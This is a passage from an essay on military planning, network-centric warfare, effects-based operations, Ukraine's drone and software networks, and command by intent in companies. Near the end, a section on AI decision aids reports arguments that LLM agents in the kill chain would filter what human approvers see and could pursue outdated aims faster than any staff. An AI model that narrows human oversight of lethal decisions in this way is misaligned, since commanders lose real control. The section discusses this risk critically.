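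American planners usually concentrate on what the enemy is most likely to do and on the most dangerous thing it could do. It also makes sense to prepare a branch when it depends on something that is slow to move. A company can turn left across a field without a prepared branch, but a floating bridge forty kilometres away will probably arrive too late unless its move was planned. Planners can prepare the earliest decision in detail and sketch the later ones, since the battle may never reach them.

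A commander can use a branch if its condition has arisen and what it depends on is still available. He should replan if no branch fits, if an assumption behind all of them has failed, or if success would no longer serve the purpose. If a storm upstream makes the river too fast for boats and floating bridges, both crossing options fail and he needs a new plan.

Incomplete reports make this harder to judge. Moltke's conduct on 25 August suggests asking what a commander would lose by waiting. Moltke could wait for better information that morning because a slight change of direction left both routes open. The commander at the river can wait until the trucks reach the junction, and then he has to choose based on what he knows.

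### What remains after the plan is gone

Suppose the storm comes and the division drops its plan. It still has bridging trucks, ammunition and fuel close to the river. Its engineers have measured the banks at two sites, so it knows which one to try when the water falls. The staff have tested their estimate of how long the trucks take to reach the river, and perhaps found it wrong. They also know which units depend on which. For example, the boats must not start until the artillery has moved its fire.

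Some of this knowledge is in people's heads. After a rehearsal, a battalion commander knows what her neighbours need from her, which she could not have learned from a statement of intent alone. The rehearsals before Sedan in 1940 similarly allowed one regiment's order to be two sentences long. Fisher (2014), in *Distinguishing Between Taskwork and Teamwork Planning in Teams*, separates planning the task from planning how people will work together. The second kind probably stays useful longer when the task changes.

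Some evidence for such benefits comes from companies. Floyd's *Strategic planning research* reviews more than thirty years of work on company planning, including recent studies of how planning affects managers' bias towards their own position and coordination between parts of the company. A company can benefit from less bias and better coordination even if it never carries out the plan.

But some of what planning leaves behind is unhelpful. Trucks parked for the wrong crossing get in the way, and measurements of a riverbank may be worthless after a flood.

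### Experiments on team planning

In *Examining Team Planning Through An Episodic Lens*, DeChurch and Haas (2008) tested three kinds of planning with 38 teams in a scavenger hunt. Deliberate planning sets a main course of action beforehand, contingency planning adds backup plans, and reactive adjustment changes the plan during the hunt. They randomly assigned teams either to plan beforehand or to a control group.

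Teams told to plan did more deliberate planning, but no more contingency planning or reactive adjustment. Reactive adjustment was most strongly linked to team effectiveness, followed by contingency planning and then deliberate planning. If this holds more widely, a commander who only tells his staff to plan will get more deliberate planning, the activity least linked to effectiveness.

The ranking is less certain than the effect of the instructions. Researchers randomly assigned which teams had to plan, but not how much each team adjusted during the game, so more capable teams may have both adjusted more and found more objects. With 38 teams, a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so ranking three correlations is difficult. Improvising is also easy in a scavenger hunt, because a team can walk somewhere else, whereas a division that needs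 a floating bridge must arrange for it in advance.

Other studies are not much more decisive. *The influence of team knowledge and formal plans* (Mathieu and Schulze, 2006) followed 29 student teams through four rounds of a business simulation and found only mixed support for its theory of how formal plans and knowledge affect performance. In *Team Adaptiveness in Dynamic Contexts*, airline crews in a flight simulator did more contingency planning during routine periods than during unusual situations, perhaps because an emergency leaves little attention to spare. That is a reason to prepare branches during quiet periods, although the crews' behaviour alone does not show that doing so improves the outcome.

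Gary Klein, the psychologist who collected statements of intent, studied what experienced people do when there is no time to plan. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 156 decisions. In more than 80 per cent of these decisions, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of a typical response. In fewer than 12 per cent, the researchers found signs that the commander had compared options side by side.

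Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A commander who recognises a situation also knows which goals are realistic, what to watch for and what should happen next. He imagines carrying out the first response that comes to mind. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the response or imagines another, and he acts on the first one that seems workable. If events contradict his expectations, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

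The commanders were recalling their own decisions and may have made their reasoning sound neater than it was. The proportions also do not measure how good the decisions were. Klein later agreed with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, that intuition is reliable only where situations are regular enough to learn from and people get good feedback. Few officers have led many river crossings against enemy fire, whereas fire commanders attend many fires. War games and rehearsals may partly make up for this lack of experience by giving officers situations they can later recognise. If so, planning would be more useful to inexperienced officers than to veterans.

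### Do detailed plans breed attachment?

People who have worked hard on a plan may be reluctant to give it up. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students decided how to invest a company's money. When an investment did badly, the students who had chosen it put more new money into it than those who had inherited the choice. Aviation researchers describe a similar problem, plan continuation bias, in which crews continue a landing despite signs that they should abandon it.

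The scavenger hunt does not settle whether planning has this effect. Teams told to plan did not adjust more during the game than other teams, which is evidence against the idea that planning helps teams adapt. But it is only weak evidence that planning made them rigid.

Leaving detail out of a plan causes its own problems. The U.S. Army's *Planning* describes a rehearsal at Hohenfels, a training area in Germany, where a battalion's senior leaders did not know how their troops would take an urban objective at night in a rainstorm. The article attributes this to poor planning and warns that such gaps become harder to fix the longer they go unnoticed. Clausewitz also worried that commanders would abandon good plans too easily.

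A better remedy is for the commander to decide in advance what would make him drop the plan. For example, he could decide the day before a river crossing to stop it if the floating bridge is not in place by noon. That decision is easier to accept then than at noon, when half the infantry is already across. He can still ignore the condition, but he will have to explain why to the people who heard him set it.

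Staw's result also suggests asking someone other than the planner whether the plan is still working. American division staffs already separate the officers who plan ahead from those who run the current battle. But the officers running the battle may not know why the planners chose a particular crossing or time, so they may be quicker to abandon the plan and more likely to abandon the wrong part of it.

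## Can information technology remove friction?

Commanders need prepared branches, backbriefs and subordinates they can trust largely because they cannot see most of what is happening. In the 1990s several American officers argued that sensors and fast networks would soon show everyone nearly the whole battlefield, and that better analysis would let planners predict how an enemy would respond to each attack. The Americans who promoted networks expected them to make subordinates more independent, whereas some German officers between the world wars had thought that radio made independent subordinates less necessary.

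### Units that coordinate themselves

The first of these ideas was network-centric warfare, a term usually credited to Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski. In *Network Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) objected to headquarters synchronizing units from above, because the force keeps pausing while reports go up and orders come down, and the enemy can recover during each pause. If every unit had the same up-to-date picture, units could adjust to one another and keep moving, which they called self-synchronization. This still required a clear commander's intent, so their proposal was close to mission command for people who can see what their neighbours are doing. Cebrowski argued in Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998) that such complex operations are best organized from the bottom up.

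Alberts, Garstka and Stein state the theory most fully in a book also called *Network Centric Warfare*. They argue that linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons gives people a shared awareness of the situation, which lets them decide faster and lets units synchronize themselves to some degree. They expect such a force to fight at a higher tempo, kill more of the enemy and lose fewer of its own people.

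At the river, the battalion commander would see on a screen that another battalion had already reached the nearest ford, and would try the next one without asking the division. Likewise, two battalions with perfect reports needed no headquarters in the simple model of the crossing.

The first steps need no prediction, because a transmitter on a vehicle can report its position. But to self-synchronize, a commander has to predict what other units will do. If the other battalion has been sitting beside the ford for twenty minutes, she has to judge whether it is about to cross, waiting for boats or giving up. Cebrowski and Garstka also expected a fast enough force to close off the enemy's options before he could use them, which assumes that someone knows what those options are.

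Alberts and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers. They called network-centric warfare "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality", and wrote that nobody knew whether it would make forces less vulnerable. They also warned that new equipment would achieve little unless armies changed their organisation, doctrine and training to suit it. Radar, for instance, helped Britain so much in 1940 because the Royal Air Force had built a new system of command around it.

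Much of the early evidence came from companies that had used networks to beat their competitors. Colonel T. X. Hammes of the U.S. Marine Corps attacked this comparison between business and war in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply to Cebrowski and Garstka. A retailer's competitors may undercut its prices, but they seldom sabotage its equipment or kill its managers, as an enemy in war would try to do.

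### Attacking the enemy as a system

David Deptula, a U.S. Air Force officer, was the principal planner of the air attacks on Iraq in 1991. In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), he argues that planners should choose targets for their effect on the enemy as a whole, instead of working through a list of things to destroy. For example, attackers can disable the air defences around Baghdad with much less force by shutting down the power grid that supplies them than by destroying every radar and missile site.

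He treats a state as a system made up of smaller systems: its leadership, essential industries, transport, population and armed forces. He expects the enemy's leaders to lose control if an attacker disables enough of these systems at once, faster than the enemy can repair them. The leaders must then give in or lose still more control.

A planner who thought this way might ask whether the division needed to cross the river at all. The table shows one alternative from the first step to the last.

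| Step | At the river | What the planner has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Find something the enemy depends on | The retreating army draws its fuel from one depot | Little, if the reconnaissance is good |
| Disable it | Aircraft destroy the pumps | How long repairs will take |
| The wider system stops | The enemy's trucks run dry by evening | Whether he has other fuel or can manage without it |
| The enemy's leaders give in | The army surrenders where it stands | How frightened, stubborn or inventive people will be |

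Engineers can help with the second row and perhaps the third. The last row depends on a decision the enemy has not made yet, and Watts counted such information among the permanent causes of friction. Deptula acknowledges that the method depends on correctly identifying which systems are essential.

The Gulf War supports the earlier steps better than the last one. The attack plan for the first 24 hours listed 152 targets, besides Iraqi army units and missile sites. According to Deptula, that was more than the U.S. Eighth Air Force had hit in 1942 and 1943 combined. Correll (2013) writes in *The Assault on EBO* that Iraq's command network no longer existed by the first morning. This must be an exaggeration, because Iraq went on launching Scud missiles for weeks and could still order its army out of Kuwait in late February. The bombing made the Iraqi air force nearly useless and badly weakened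 the army. But 38 days of it did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait on the coalition's terms, and the coalition had to send in ground troops.

### What networks improved

Networks have helped most where people needed to know the positions of things that sensors could easily find. In the mid-1990s the U.S. Air Force compared two groups of F-15 pilots, one that shared information only by voice and one that also had a data link showing each pilot's radar contacts on everyone's screen. RAND researchers later analysed the results of more than 12,000 training sorties. In daylight, pilots with voice alone shot down about three opponents for each aircraft they lost, compared with about eight for those with the link.

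RAND also studied the Stryker brigade, a U.S. Army unit with wheeled armoured vehicles and a digital network. A team led by Daniel Gonzales compared the brigade's attack on a mock town in a 2003 exercise in Louisiana with the usual performance of light infantry brigades that had no such network. The researchers estimated that the Stryker brigade had about 80 per cent of the information it needed, compared with 10 per cent for the light infantry. Its commander could make important decisions in about three hours instead of 24. The light infantry lost around ten soldiers for every enemy casualty, and the Stryker brigade lost about one.

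These are large differences, but the brigades differed in much more than their networks. The Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles, more infantry and a whole squadron for reconnaissance. A brigade with those advantages would probably have done better even with ordinary radios, and a single exercise cannot show by how much.

These causes are even harder to separate in a real war. *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) compares two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had few digital communications, in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. But the 101st had several times as many soldiers as either brigade, and the insurgency grew much worse after it left.

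During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many American and British vehicles carried Blue Force Tracker, which showed friendly units as symbols on a digital map. Garstka told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that forces had never had such a picture on that scale before. Neither Moltke in 1914 nor Schwarzkopf in 1991 had anything like it. It must have saved a lot of time.

Some of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. By then Cebrowski was running the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, whose booklet *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* credits networks with "profound increases in capability and performance". The same office sponsored *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues, which examines the main American ground force in Iraq. Another study, *US/UK Coalition Combat Operations in OIF*, lists an officer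 from the programme that managed the tracking system among its reviewers. The findings may still be right, but few outsiders checked them.

### What the screens left out

On 2 April 2003 an American armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates, south-west of Baghdad. The bridge was one of the most important pieces of ground in the campaign, yet Marcone said afterwards that he had received almost no information about who was defending it. That night about three Iraqi brigades, with thousands of soldiers and dozens of tanks, attacked him. His battalion of roughly a thousand won because it had better tanks, training and air support. Marcone knew where his own vehicles were throughout the battle, but he did not know the Iraqi brigades were there until they reached his battalion.

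Garstka conceded that the picture of the enemy was much less clear than that of friendly forces, and noted that the two were on separate networks. Merging the networks would have helped, but the enemy would still have been harder to track, because American vehicles broadcast their own positions while the Iraqis were trying to hide theirs.

Even friendly forces could go unrecognised. During the same invasion, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had seconds to decide and lacked a working data link to the rest of the air defence network, so they trusted the software.

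People can also misinterpret a clear picture. In February 2010, a crew in Nevada flying an American Predator drone watched three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for several hours, while analysts in Florida watched the same video. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. The analysts had reported seeing children, but the crew, who were also following radio calls and dozens of typed messages, did not pass the reports on clearly. The crew expected to see insurgents and mostly interpreted new information to fit that expectation.

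The most famous test of both ideas was Millennium Challenge, an exercise that U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and others in simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side. The American side knocked out his microwave towers and fibre-optic lines, expecting him to switch to satellite and mobile phones that it could listen to. He sent messages by motorcycle instead. When the Americans demanded his surrender, he attacked first with missiles and small boats, and in the simulation he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

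The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. They later restricted what Van Riper could do, and he stepped down as commander. In its report, the command acknowledged that these restrictions had eventually scripted the outcome. The organisers had some reason to continue, since thousands of troops still had other things to practise. Defenders of the exercise also point out that the rules had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore. Van Riper was not neutral either, since according to Correll he had led the opposition to effects-based operations since the 1990s.

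A single attack in a flawed simulation is poor evidence of how a real fleet would perform. The use of motorcycles is more informative because it shows exactly where the American reasoning went wrong. The strikes on the towers and cables worked as planned, but the planners wrongly predicted how their opponent would respond.

### Lebanon and Mattis's order

Israel tried similar ideas in a real war in 2006. After the Lebanese militia Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, Israel began with a bombing campaign and for weeks sent in only limited ground forces. Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days and was still firing heavily on the last day.

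General James Mattis made this one of his main examples two years later, when he headed Joint Forces Command. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* cites a U.S. Army study which found that some Israeli officers believed precise air attacks on critical systems could completely immobilise an enemy. Their doctrine aimed to give Hezbollah a "cognitive perception of defeat". Thousands of officers had to carry out orders in this language, but many could not understand it, and commanders interpreted the same orders differently.

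Neglected training probably contributed more to Israel's difficulties in the war than Mattis's account suggests. Israeli soldiers had spent years policing the Palestinian territories, and many reservists had hardly practised fighting as part of a larger force. Israelis also criticised brigade commanders who stayed behind the border in front of plasma screens. Mattis acknowledges several causes, and his evidence on Lebanon is second-hand.

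In August 2008 he ordered his command to stop using, sponsoring or exporting effects-based operations and two related methods of analysis. He objected mainly that the approach required unattainable knowledge of the enemy and assumed that planners could predict how societies and leaders would react. He also thought that it encouraged micromanagement, led headquarters to demand too much information and produced unclear orders. He wanted to return to clear commander's intent and mission orders. But he kept the analysis of targets in what he called closed systems, such as power grids, roads and railways, where planners can measure the effects of an attack.

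Supporters of air power replied that Mattis had attacked his own command's version of the idea. Correll points out that Joint Forces Command had added the two methods of analysis, including system-of-systems analysis, over the Air Force's objections. Two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, complained that the command had burdened a useful concept with "an unworkable software approach to war". In extracts published by Small Wars Journal, they call the order ill-advised. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original principles neither restricted initiative nor required perfect intelligence. Even Van Riper conceded that Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about systems, and blamed the command's variant for most of the damage.

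Correll adds that ground officers felt threatened by the approach because they might lose money and influence. He may be right about their motives, but those motives don't affect whether planners can predict an enemy's reaction.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Mattis accepted effects-based operations for the earlier steps of the causal chain, where the approach had worked in 1991, and rejected it for the last step. His opponents increasingly defended it as a way of thinking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reports airmen's view that effects-based operations might have helped in Iraq by making planners decide in advance what outcome they wanted and what resources it required. That is good advice, but a commander who writes a clear end state already follows it. The new claim in effects-based operations was that analysis could trace an attack all the way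 to the enemy's surrender, and its defenders had mostly stopped making it.

### Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has fought with a network much like the kind Cebrowski advocated. Its Delta software combines reports, unit positions and drone video on a shared map. Artillery crews use apps such as Kropyva to calculate their aim on a tablet. According to early press accounts, another program, GIS Arta, cut the time between finding a target and firing from twenty minutes to about one. Nobody has tested that figure properly, but a large reduction is plausible, because an observer no longer has to pass coordinates through several headquarters.

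Russia responded by jamming the signals. In 2023 researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. Daniel Patt, an American defence researcher, told Congress that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by GPS, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but that this fell to 6 per cent within weeks. From 2024 both armies increasingly flew drones that trail a long optical fibre. Jamming does not affect these drones, but the fibre can snag or break.

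The network also made Ukraine dependent on equipment it did not control. In July 2025 a fault in the satellite internet service Starlink cut off Ukrainian units along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Russian units had come to rely on smuggled Starlink terminals, and they lost access too in February 2026, when Ukraine and Starlink's owner, SpaceX, began to block terminals not registered with the Ukrainian authorities.

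So many drones watch the front in Ukraine that it has become very difficult to move vehicles near it unseen. Yet in August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by invading the Kursk region. Russian officers had reportedly received warnings that Ukrainian troops were gathering, but the troops could have been there to defend the border. Ukraine also kept the plan secret within its own force, and many soldiers learned of it only a day or so beforehand. The need for surprise limited shared awareness, because the enemy may find out anything the whole force knows.

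Video has not stopped officers from sending false reports either. In November 2025 the head of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russian troops had captured Kupiansk. Three weeks later Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, filmed himself at the entrance to the city. Moltke had far fewer means of checking when the Sixth Army misled him in 1914.

### Who decides when everyone can watch?

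A soldier in a trench may see fifty metres, while the battalion's command post can see the next three tree lines from above. Ukrainian battalions have therefore often guided small assault groups by radio, sometimes turn by turn. Unlike the commander with the touch screen in the Marine Corps's story, the person at the screen often knows more than the people on the ground. Live video can easily give a headquarters enough information for central control to work better for decisions such as whether to cross a field now.

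This argument is weaker at higher levels of command. Ukrainian officers have complained publicly about generals who watch the same video and interfere with companies or even squads. Such a general sees the field but doesn't know how tired the men are or what the battalion has promised its neighbour. He also has less time to think about next week, which nobody below him can do for him.

Other conditions have favoured local control. Drones made it dangerous to gather troops, so by 2025 two or three soldiers might hold a position for weeks while other drones brought them food and ammunition. When jamming cuts their radio, they have to decide for themselves. Overall, drone video seems to have given the most power to battalion command posts and drone units, which are close to the fighting but can see far beyond it. The evidence for this is mostly interviews and reporting, since nobody has counted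 who makes which decisions.

Cebrowski and other supporters of network-centric warfare expected shared awareness to flatten the hierarchy. Ukraine has some of the best battlefield software in the world, but in 2025 it began adding permanent corps headquarters above its brigades. Before that, temporary headquarters often commanded brigades they hardly knew, and brigades came and went too quickly to build trust. The software had not removed the need for a commander who was responsible for the same few brigades every day.

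Ukraine also uses video to influence its units without giving them orders. Drone units earn points for each hit they can prove on film, and they exchange the points for new equipment. In 2025 the government raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12, showing hundreds of units what it now wanted while leaving the method to them. But it is much easier to prove on film that a vehicle was destroyed than that a crew protected its neighbour's flank, so units may neglect useful work that earns no points.

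### Decision aids that use AI

AI has most clearly helped military staffs work faster and with fewer people. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a U.S. Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps find and track targets, did with about 20 people what had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. In a U.S. Air Force experiment in 2025, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human planners took about sixteen minutes to produce three. The general who described the result said not all of the software's plans were viable. In a later round, the Air Force found that the best software produced viable plans more often than its human teams did.

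Faster planning would have helped the division at the river, but someone would still have had to choose among ten plans. These experiments also did not show whether commanders with such software do better against an enemy who studies the software and tries to deceive it, as Van Riper would have.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) thinks that agents built on large language models will change command more deeply. She imagines a commander who tells an agent in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent decides which sensors to use, which conflicting reports to believe and when it has enough evidence. It therefore takes over both initiative and interpretation, and the person who approves the final decision sees only what the agent has selected. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data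 and manage battles where lives are at stake.

She bases this argument on how the agents work, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with using them this way. A general's human staff also choose what he sees, but generals have long experience of how staff officers make mistakes and much less of how these agents do.

The U.S. government is moving in the direction that worries her. Its military AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let people direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language. According to Davidovic, the unit wanted commanders to be able to state their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. A good statement of intent contains much of the same information.

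Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the National Defense University, agree that human involvement comes too late if it starts with approving an AI's proposed strike. By then the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in a way that leaves the human little choice. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and numerical weights. Lasting elements such as the intent would steadily influence the software while it adapted quickly to local events.

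They report no test of this and don't explain how to turn a preference like the division commander's for speed over strength into weights. A steady influence could also do harm if the commander changes his mind and nobody updates the weights, because the software will then pursue the old aim faster than any staff could.

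## Does command by intent work in companies?

Large companies also pass goals down through several levels, to people who often know more about their own customers and machines than the board does. Stephen Bungay, a military historian who spent 17 years at the Boston Consulting Group, thinks managers can borrow the Prussian approach. In his 2011 book *The Art of Action*, he calls his version "directed opportunism". Economists have studied a related but different question, whether companies do better when local managers make more of the decisions.

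### Three gaps

Bungay traces friction in companies to three gaps. Leaders typically respond to all three by demanding more detail, according to the management blog Leadership Reverie (2024). *Closing Implementation Gaps*, a review of his book in strategy+business, explains what he recommends instead.

| Gap | Lies between | Usual reaction | Bungay's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What managers would like to know and what they know | More analysis | Plan only as far ahead as circumstances allow |
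| Alignment | What managers ask people to do and what people do | More instructions | State the aim and the reason, and let each level work out its own part |
| Effects | What managers expect actions to achieve and what they achieve | More controls | Let people adjust their actions within set limits |

Each reaction seems sensible but can make matters worse. Analysis takes time, and Bungay (2011), in *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy*, complains that companies often finish approving their targets six months into the year they cover. Longer instructions are less likely to fit the situation that occurs, and Bungay adds in *Strategy as Intent* that they shake people's confidence when events turn out differently. Controls encourage people to work towards whatever the company measures, even if it matters less than their previous work.

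Bungay also argues that more alignment doesn't require less autonomy. Managers normally take away some of their subordinates' freedom when they are working at cross purposes. He credits the elder Moltke with realising that people who agree on what to achieve and why can safely have more freedom over how to do it. That is often true, but Moltke himself took control of the roads in August 1870, when two of his armies needed the same ones.

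Bungay's most useful advice may be his test of whether an intent is clear enough. Suppose a company wants sales to grow by 5 per cent and a profit margin of 15 per cent. A salesman can win a large order that would raise growth to 6 per cent but cut the margin to 12 per cent. If he cannot tell whether to take the order, the intent is not clear enough, because his superiors have given him two targets without saying which matters more.

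### From the board's aim to a team's task

Bungay demonstrates his briefing format with a fictional engineer called Joe, who is setting up a low-cost development centre in Asia for an information services company. Six months into the project, a technician asks Joe what they are trying to achieve. The strategy document is little help. In it, the company promises great service, a new culture and superior shareholder value, and Joe's colleagues guess that marketing, human resources and finance each contributed to it.

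In its first attempt at an intent, the team promises faster development, high quality, low costs, more revenue and better margins. Joe then explains that competitors are taking market share, the old products make good service too expensive, and every lost account makes recovery harder. The team also works out what the two levels above it want. It concludes that nobody could increase revenue in this market, and that its job is to help stop the losses.

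| Level | What to achieve | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Transform the business within three years | To provide better service and financial results |
| Technology group | Build a coherent set of products that are easy to service | So that sales and marketing can increase revenue |
| Joe's centre | Get the critical products to market faster | So that the sales force can stop losing market share by the end of the year |
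| One of Joe's managers | Identify the critical products | So that the centre can get them to market faster |

The team chooses three measures: whether it delivers the agreed products on time and on budget, whether market share in Asia holds steady over the year, and whether development costs fall by 20 per cent. These differ from its official targets. Part of Joe's bonus depends on the number of new products, which he could easily increase by finishing the simplest ones first. He promises to renegotiate.

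Next, the team divides its intent into four tasks. Someone has to identify the critical products among the more than 250 in development, which nobody has been doing. Other people will develop those products faster, improve and support existing ones, and reduce costs. Faster development is the main effort, so if Joe loses staff during the year, he will move engineers there from support. Finally, the team sets its boundaries. It can do whatever saves time, provided it meets minimum standards for quality and cost, which Joe and other departments have to agree on.

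Joe gives each of the four managers until the end of the following week to explain how they will do their task. Bungay ends the story there, but suppose the first manager says in her backbrief that she will keep 20 products that many clients could use and drop those made for a single client. The support manager then says he will start by improving two of the products she wants to drop. Because they brief Joe together, he hears about the conflict before anyone wastes a month's work. Joe also has to brief his own superiors, who may realise that the bonus scheme rewards the wrong thing.

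The briefing can go out of date, like any statement of intent. The template in *Extract from The Art of Action* therefore includes the questions of whether the situation has changed and, if so, whether the aim needs to change or only the tasks.

### Cases and evidence

Bungay supports his method mainly with examples. Jack Welch quoted Moltke in a speech to the New York financial community in December 1981, shortly after he took over General Electric. At a technology company that Bungay does not name, the chief executive told all staff that a new technology platform took priority over revenue growth if the two conflicted. So when a colleague with an unhappy client asked to borrow engineers from the project, a manager there could refuse in a five-minute phone call.

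This is a good example of how the method should work, but Bungay chose it because it worked. In his doctoral thesis, *The Wider Utility of Mission Command*, Yardley (2009) concludes from ten interviews that people can adapt mission command to work outside the military. Neither he nor Bungay compares companies that use the method with similar ones that do not.

The best quantitative work concerns decentralization more broadly. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) studied how manufacturers coped with the recession that began in 2008. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers,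 and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing. The researchers also used a U.S. Census Bureau survey of American plants, then compared sales growth across 1,330 firms and 8,800 plants.

In industries whose exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2 per cent a year at the more decentralized firms and by 11.8 per cent at the more centralized ones. In other industries, the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Among the American plants in the industries that were hit, the decentralized ones did better by 3.5 points, almost the same gap as among the firms. Decentralized firms had not been growing faster before the crisis, and their advantage disappeared after about five years.

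Aghion and colleagues attribute the advantage to turbulence, which makes local knowledge more valuable. Decentralized plants did relatively better in industries where manufacturers were adding and dropping more products. Freedom over products and sales also mattered more than freedom over hiring and investment. The advantage held even between plants of the same company, so it probably didn't arise just because decentralized companies were better run.

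However, the researchers could not randomly assign companies to be decentralized, and the American managers recalled in 2010 how their plants had made decisions in 2005. More seriously for Bungay, the researchers measured who could decide, not whether anyone had explained the purpose. A plant would have counted as decentralized even if its manager had complete authority but no idea what headquarters wanted.

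Many companies tighten control in a crisis. Bakonyi and Murakozy (2019), in *Centralization of strategic decisions during the Great Recession*, analysed a survey of more than 14,000 manufacturers in seven European countries. Firms whose sales fell further were more likely to centralize, and those that centralized grew more slowly afterwards. The researchers allowed for the size of the fall, but centralizing may not have caused the slower growth, because bosses may also take control when they see problems that sales figures do not yet show.

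Randomized trials avoid this difficulty, although each covers only part of what Bungay recommends. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) describes a trial fairly close to command by intent. The chief executive of a retail chain asked some store managers to "do what they can" to stop employees quitting, and left the method to them. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter. The effect faded after nine months and returned after a reminder. Sales did not change, but the managers spent more time on their staff and less on customers. The chief executive had not told them what to give up, so they had to decide for themselves. The researchers did not test whether detailed instructions would have worked better.

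Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, tested whether controls do harm. A German bakery chain with 145 stores required its workers to fill in many checklists and to record whether they had smiled at customers. The chain abolished two checklists that staff considered time-consuming and of little value in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales in those stores rose by 2.7 per cent, with no measurable increase in waste or theft.

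Before the trial, regional managers predicted which stores would benefit from dropping the checklists. Sales rose by 5 per cent in those stores and not at all in the others. The managers therefore knew where the checklists did harm, but the company had never let them choose which stores should use the lists. After the trial, the company abolished one of the two checklists everywhere but brought back the other, which helped workers coordinate production. Bungay is right that controls can backfire, but some prevent the confusion that independent teams would otherwise cause.

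Giving people more authority can also make results less consistent. *The Trade-Offs of Letting Local Managers Make Hiring Decisions* describes a twelve-month trial in a Chinese chain of 111 stores. When store managers could choose their own staff, sales rose by 7 to 8 per cent, but some stores made expensive mistakes. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best and colleagues, reports that when the researchers gave government purchasing officers in Pakistan more autonomy, the officers paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were greater where the officials who approved purchases tended to delay them.

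Local control is not always cheaper than central control. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) uses two years of daily data on 634 store managers to estimate what would happen if headquarters managed their stock. Taking decisions away from unskilled managers would cut costs, but headquarters, like a division commander relying on an old report, would learn about demand too late, which would offset the savings.

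### How companies differ from armies

Disputed goals are probably the biggest obstacle to using command by intent in companies. Bungay's method needs someone at the top to decide the company's goals. In his own example, Joe's team has to guess the company's intent from a document that several departments seem to have patched together. Joe also answers to both a regional boss and a functional boss. If they disagree, a clear statement of intent from one of them will not help him much.

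Employees may also understand the goal and oppose it. One of Joe's technicians points out that some of them may be the next to lose their jobs. A plant manager may know that headquarters needs to close a plant, but he is unlikely to volunteer his own. Aghion and colleagues treat such conflicts as the main argument for centralizing in a crisis, although the decentralized firms in their study did better on average. Generals also disagree about goals, but a common superior who is willing to give an order can usually settle the matter.

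Incentives cause similar trouble, because many people will follow a bonus even when it contradicts the intent. Armies have this problem too (German generals competed for medals and promotion, for example), but companies often specify exactly what they will pay for. Bungay expects team leaders to renegotiate their targets, but someone in Joe's position may have no power over the bonus scheme. In the Chinese trial, local hiring worked better in stores where the managers' incentives matched the company's interests.

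Companies' lack of long shared training also matters, but perhaps less than officers think. The Australian Army Research Centre contrasts an army, which builds trust through education, training and shared experience, with a chief executive hired from outside. Yet Shattuck found no sign that military company commanders who had served longer under the same superior understood his intent better. Businesspeople also get more practice at their real job. A store manager sees sales figures every day, while an officer may train for a whole career without fighting a battle. Inexperienced staff are a bigger problem, since they may depend on instructions. In the bakery trial, unskilled workers were more likely to quit after the checklists were removed.

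High turnover is a problem for command by intent in some companies, because employees who leave take their understanding of the company with them. It is not a general objection to the method, because the officers in Shattuck's experiment had not served together for long either, and many companies keep their managers for years.

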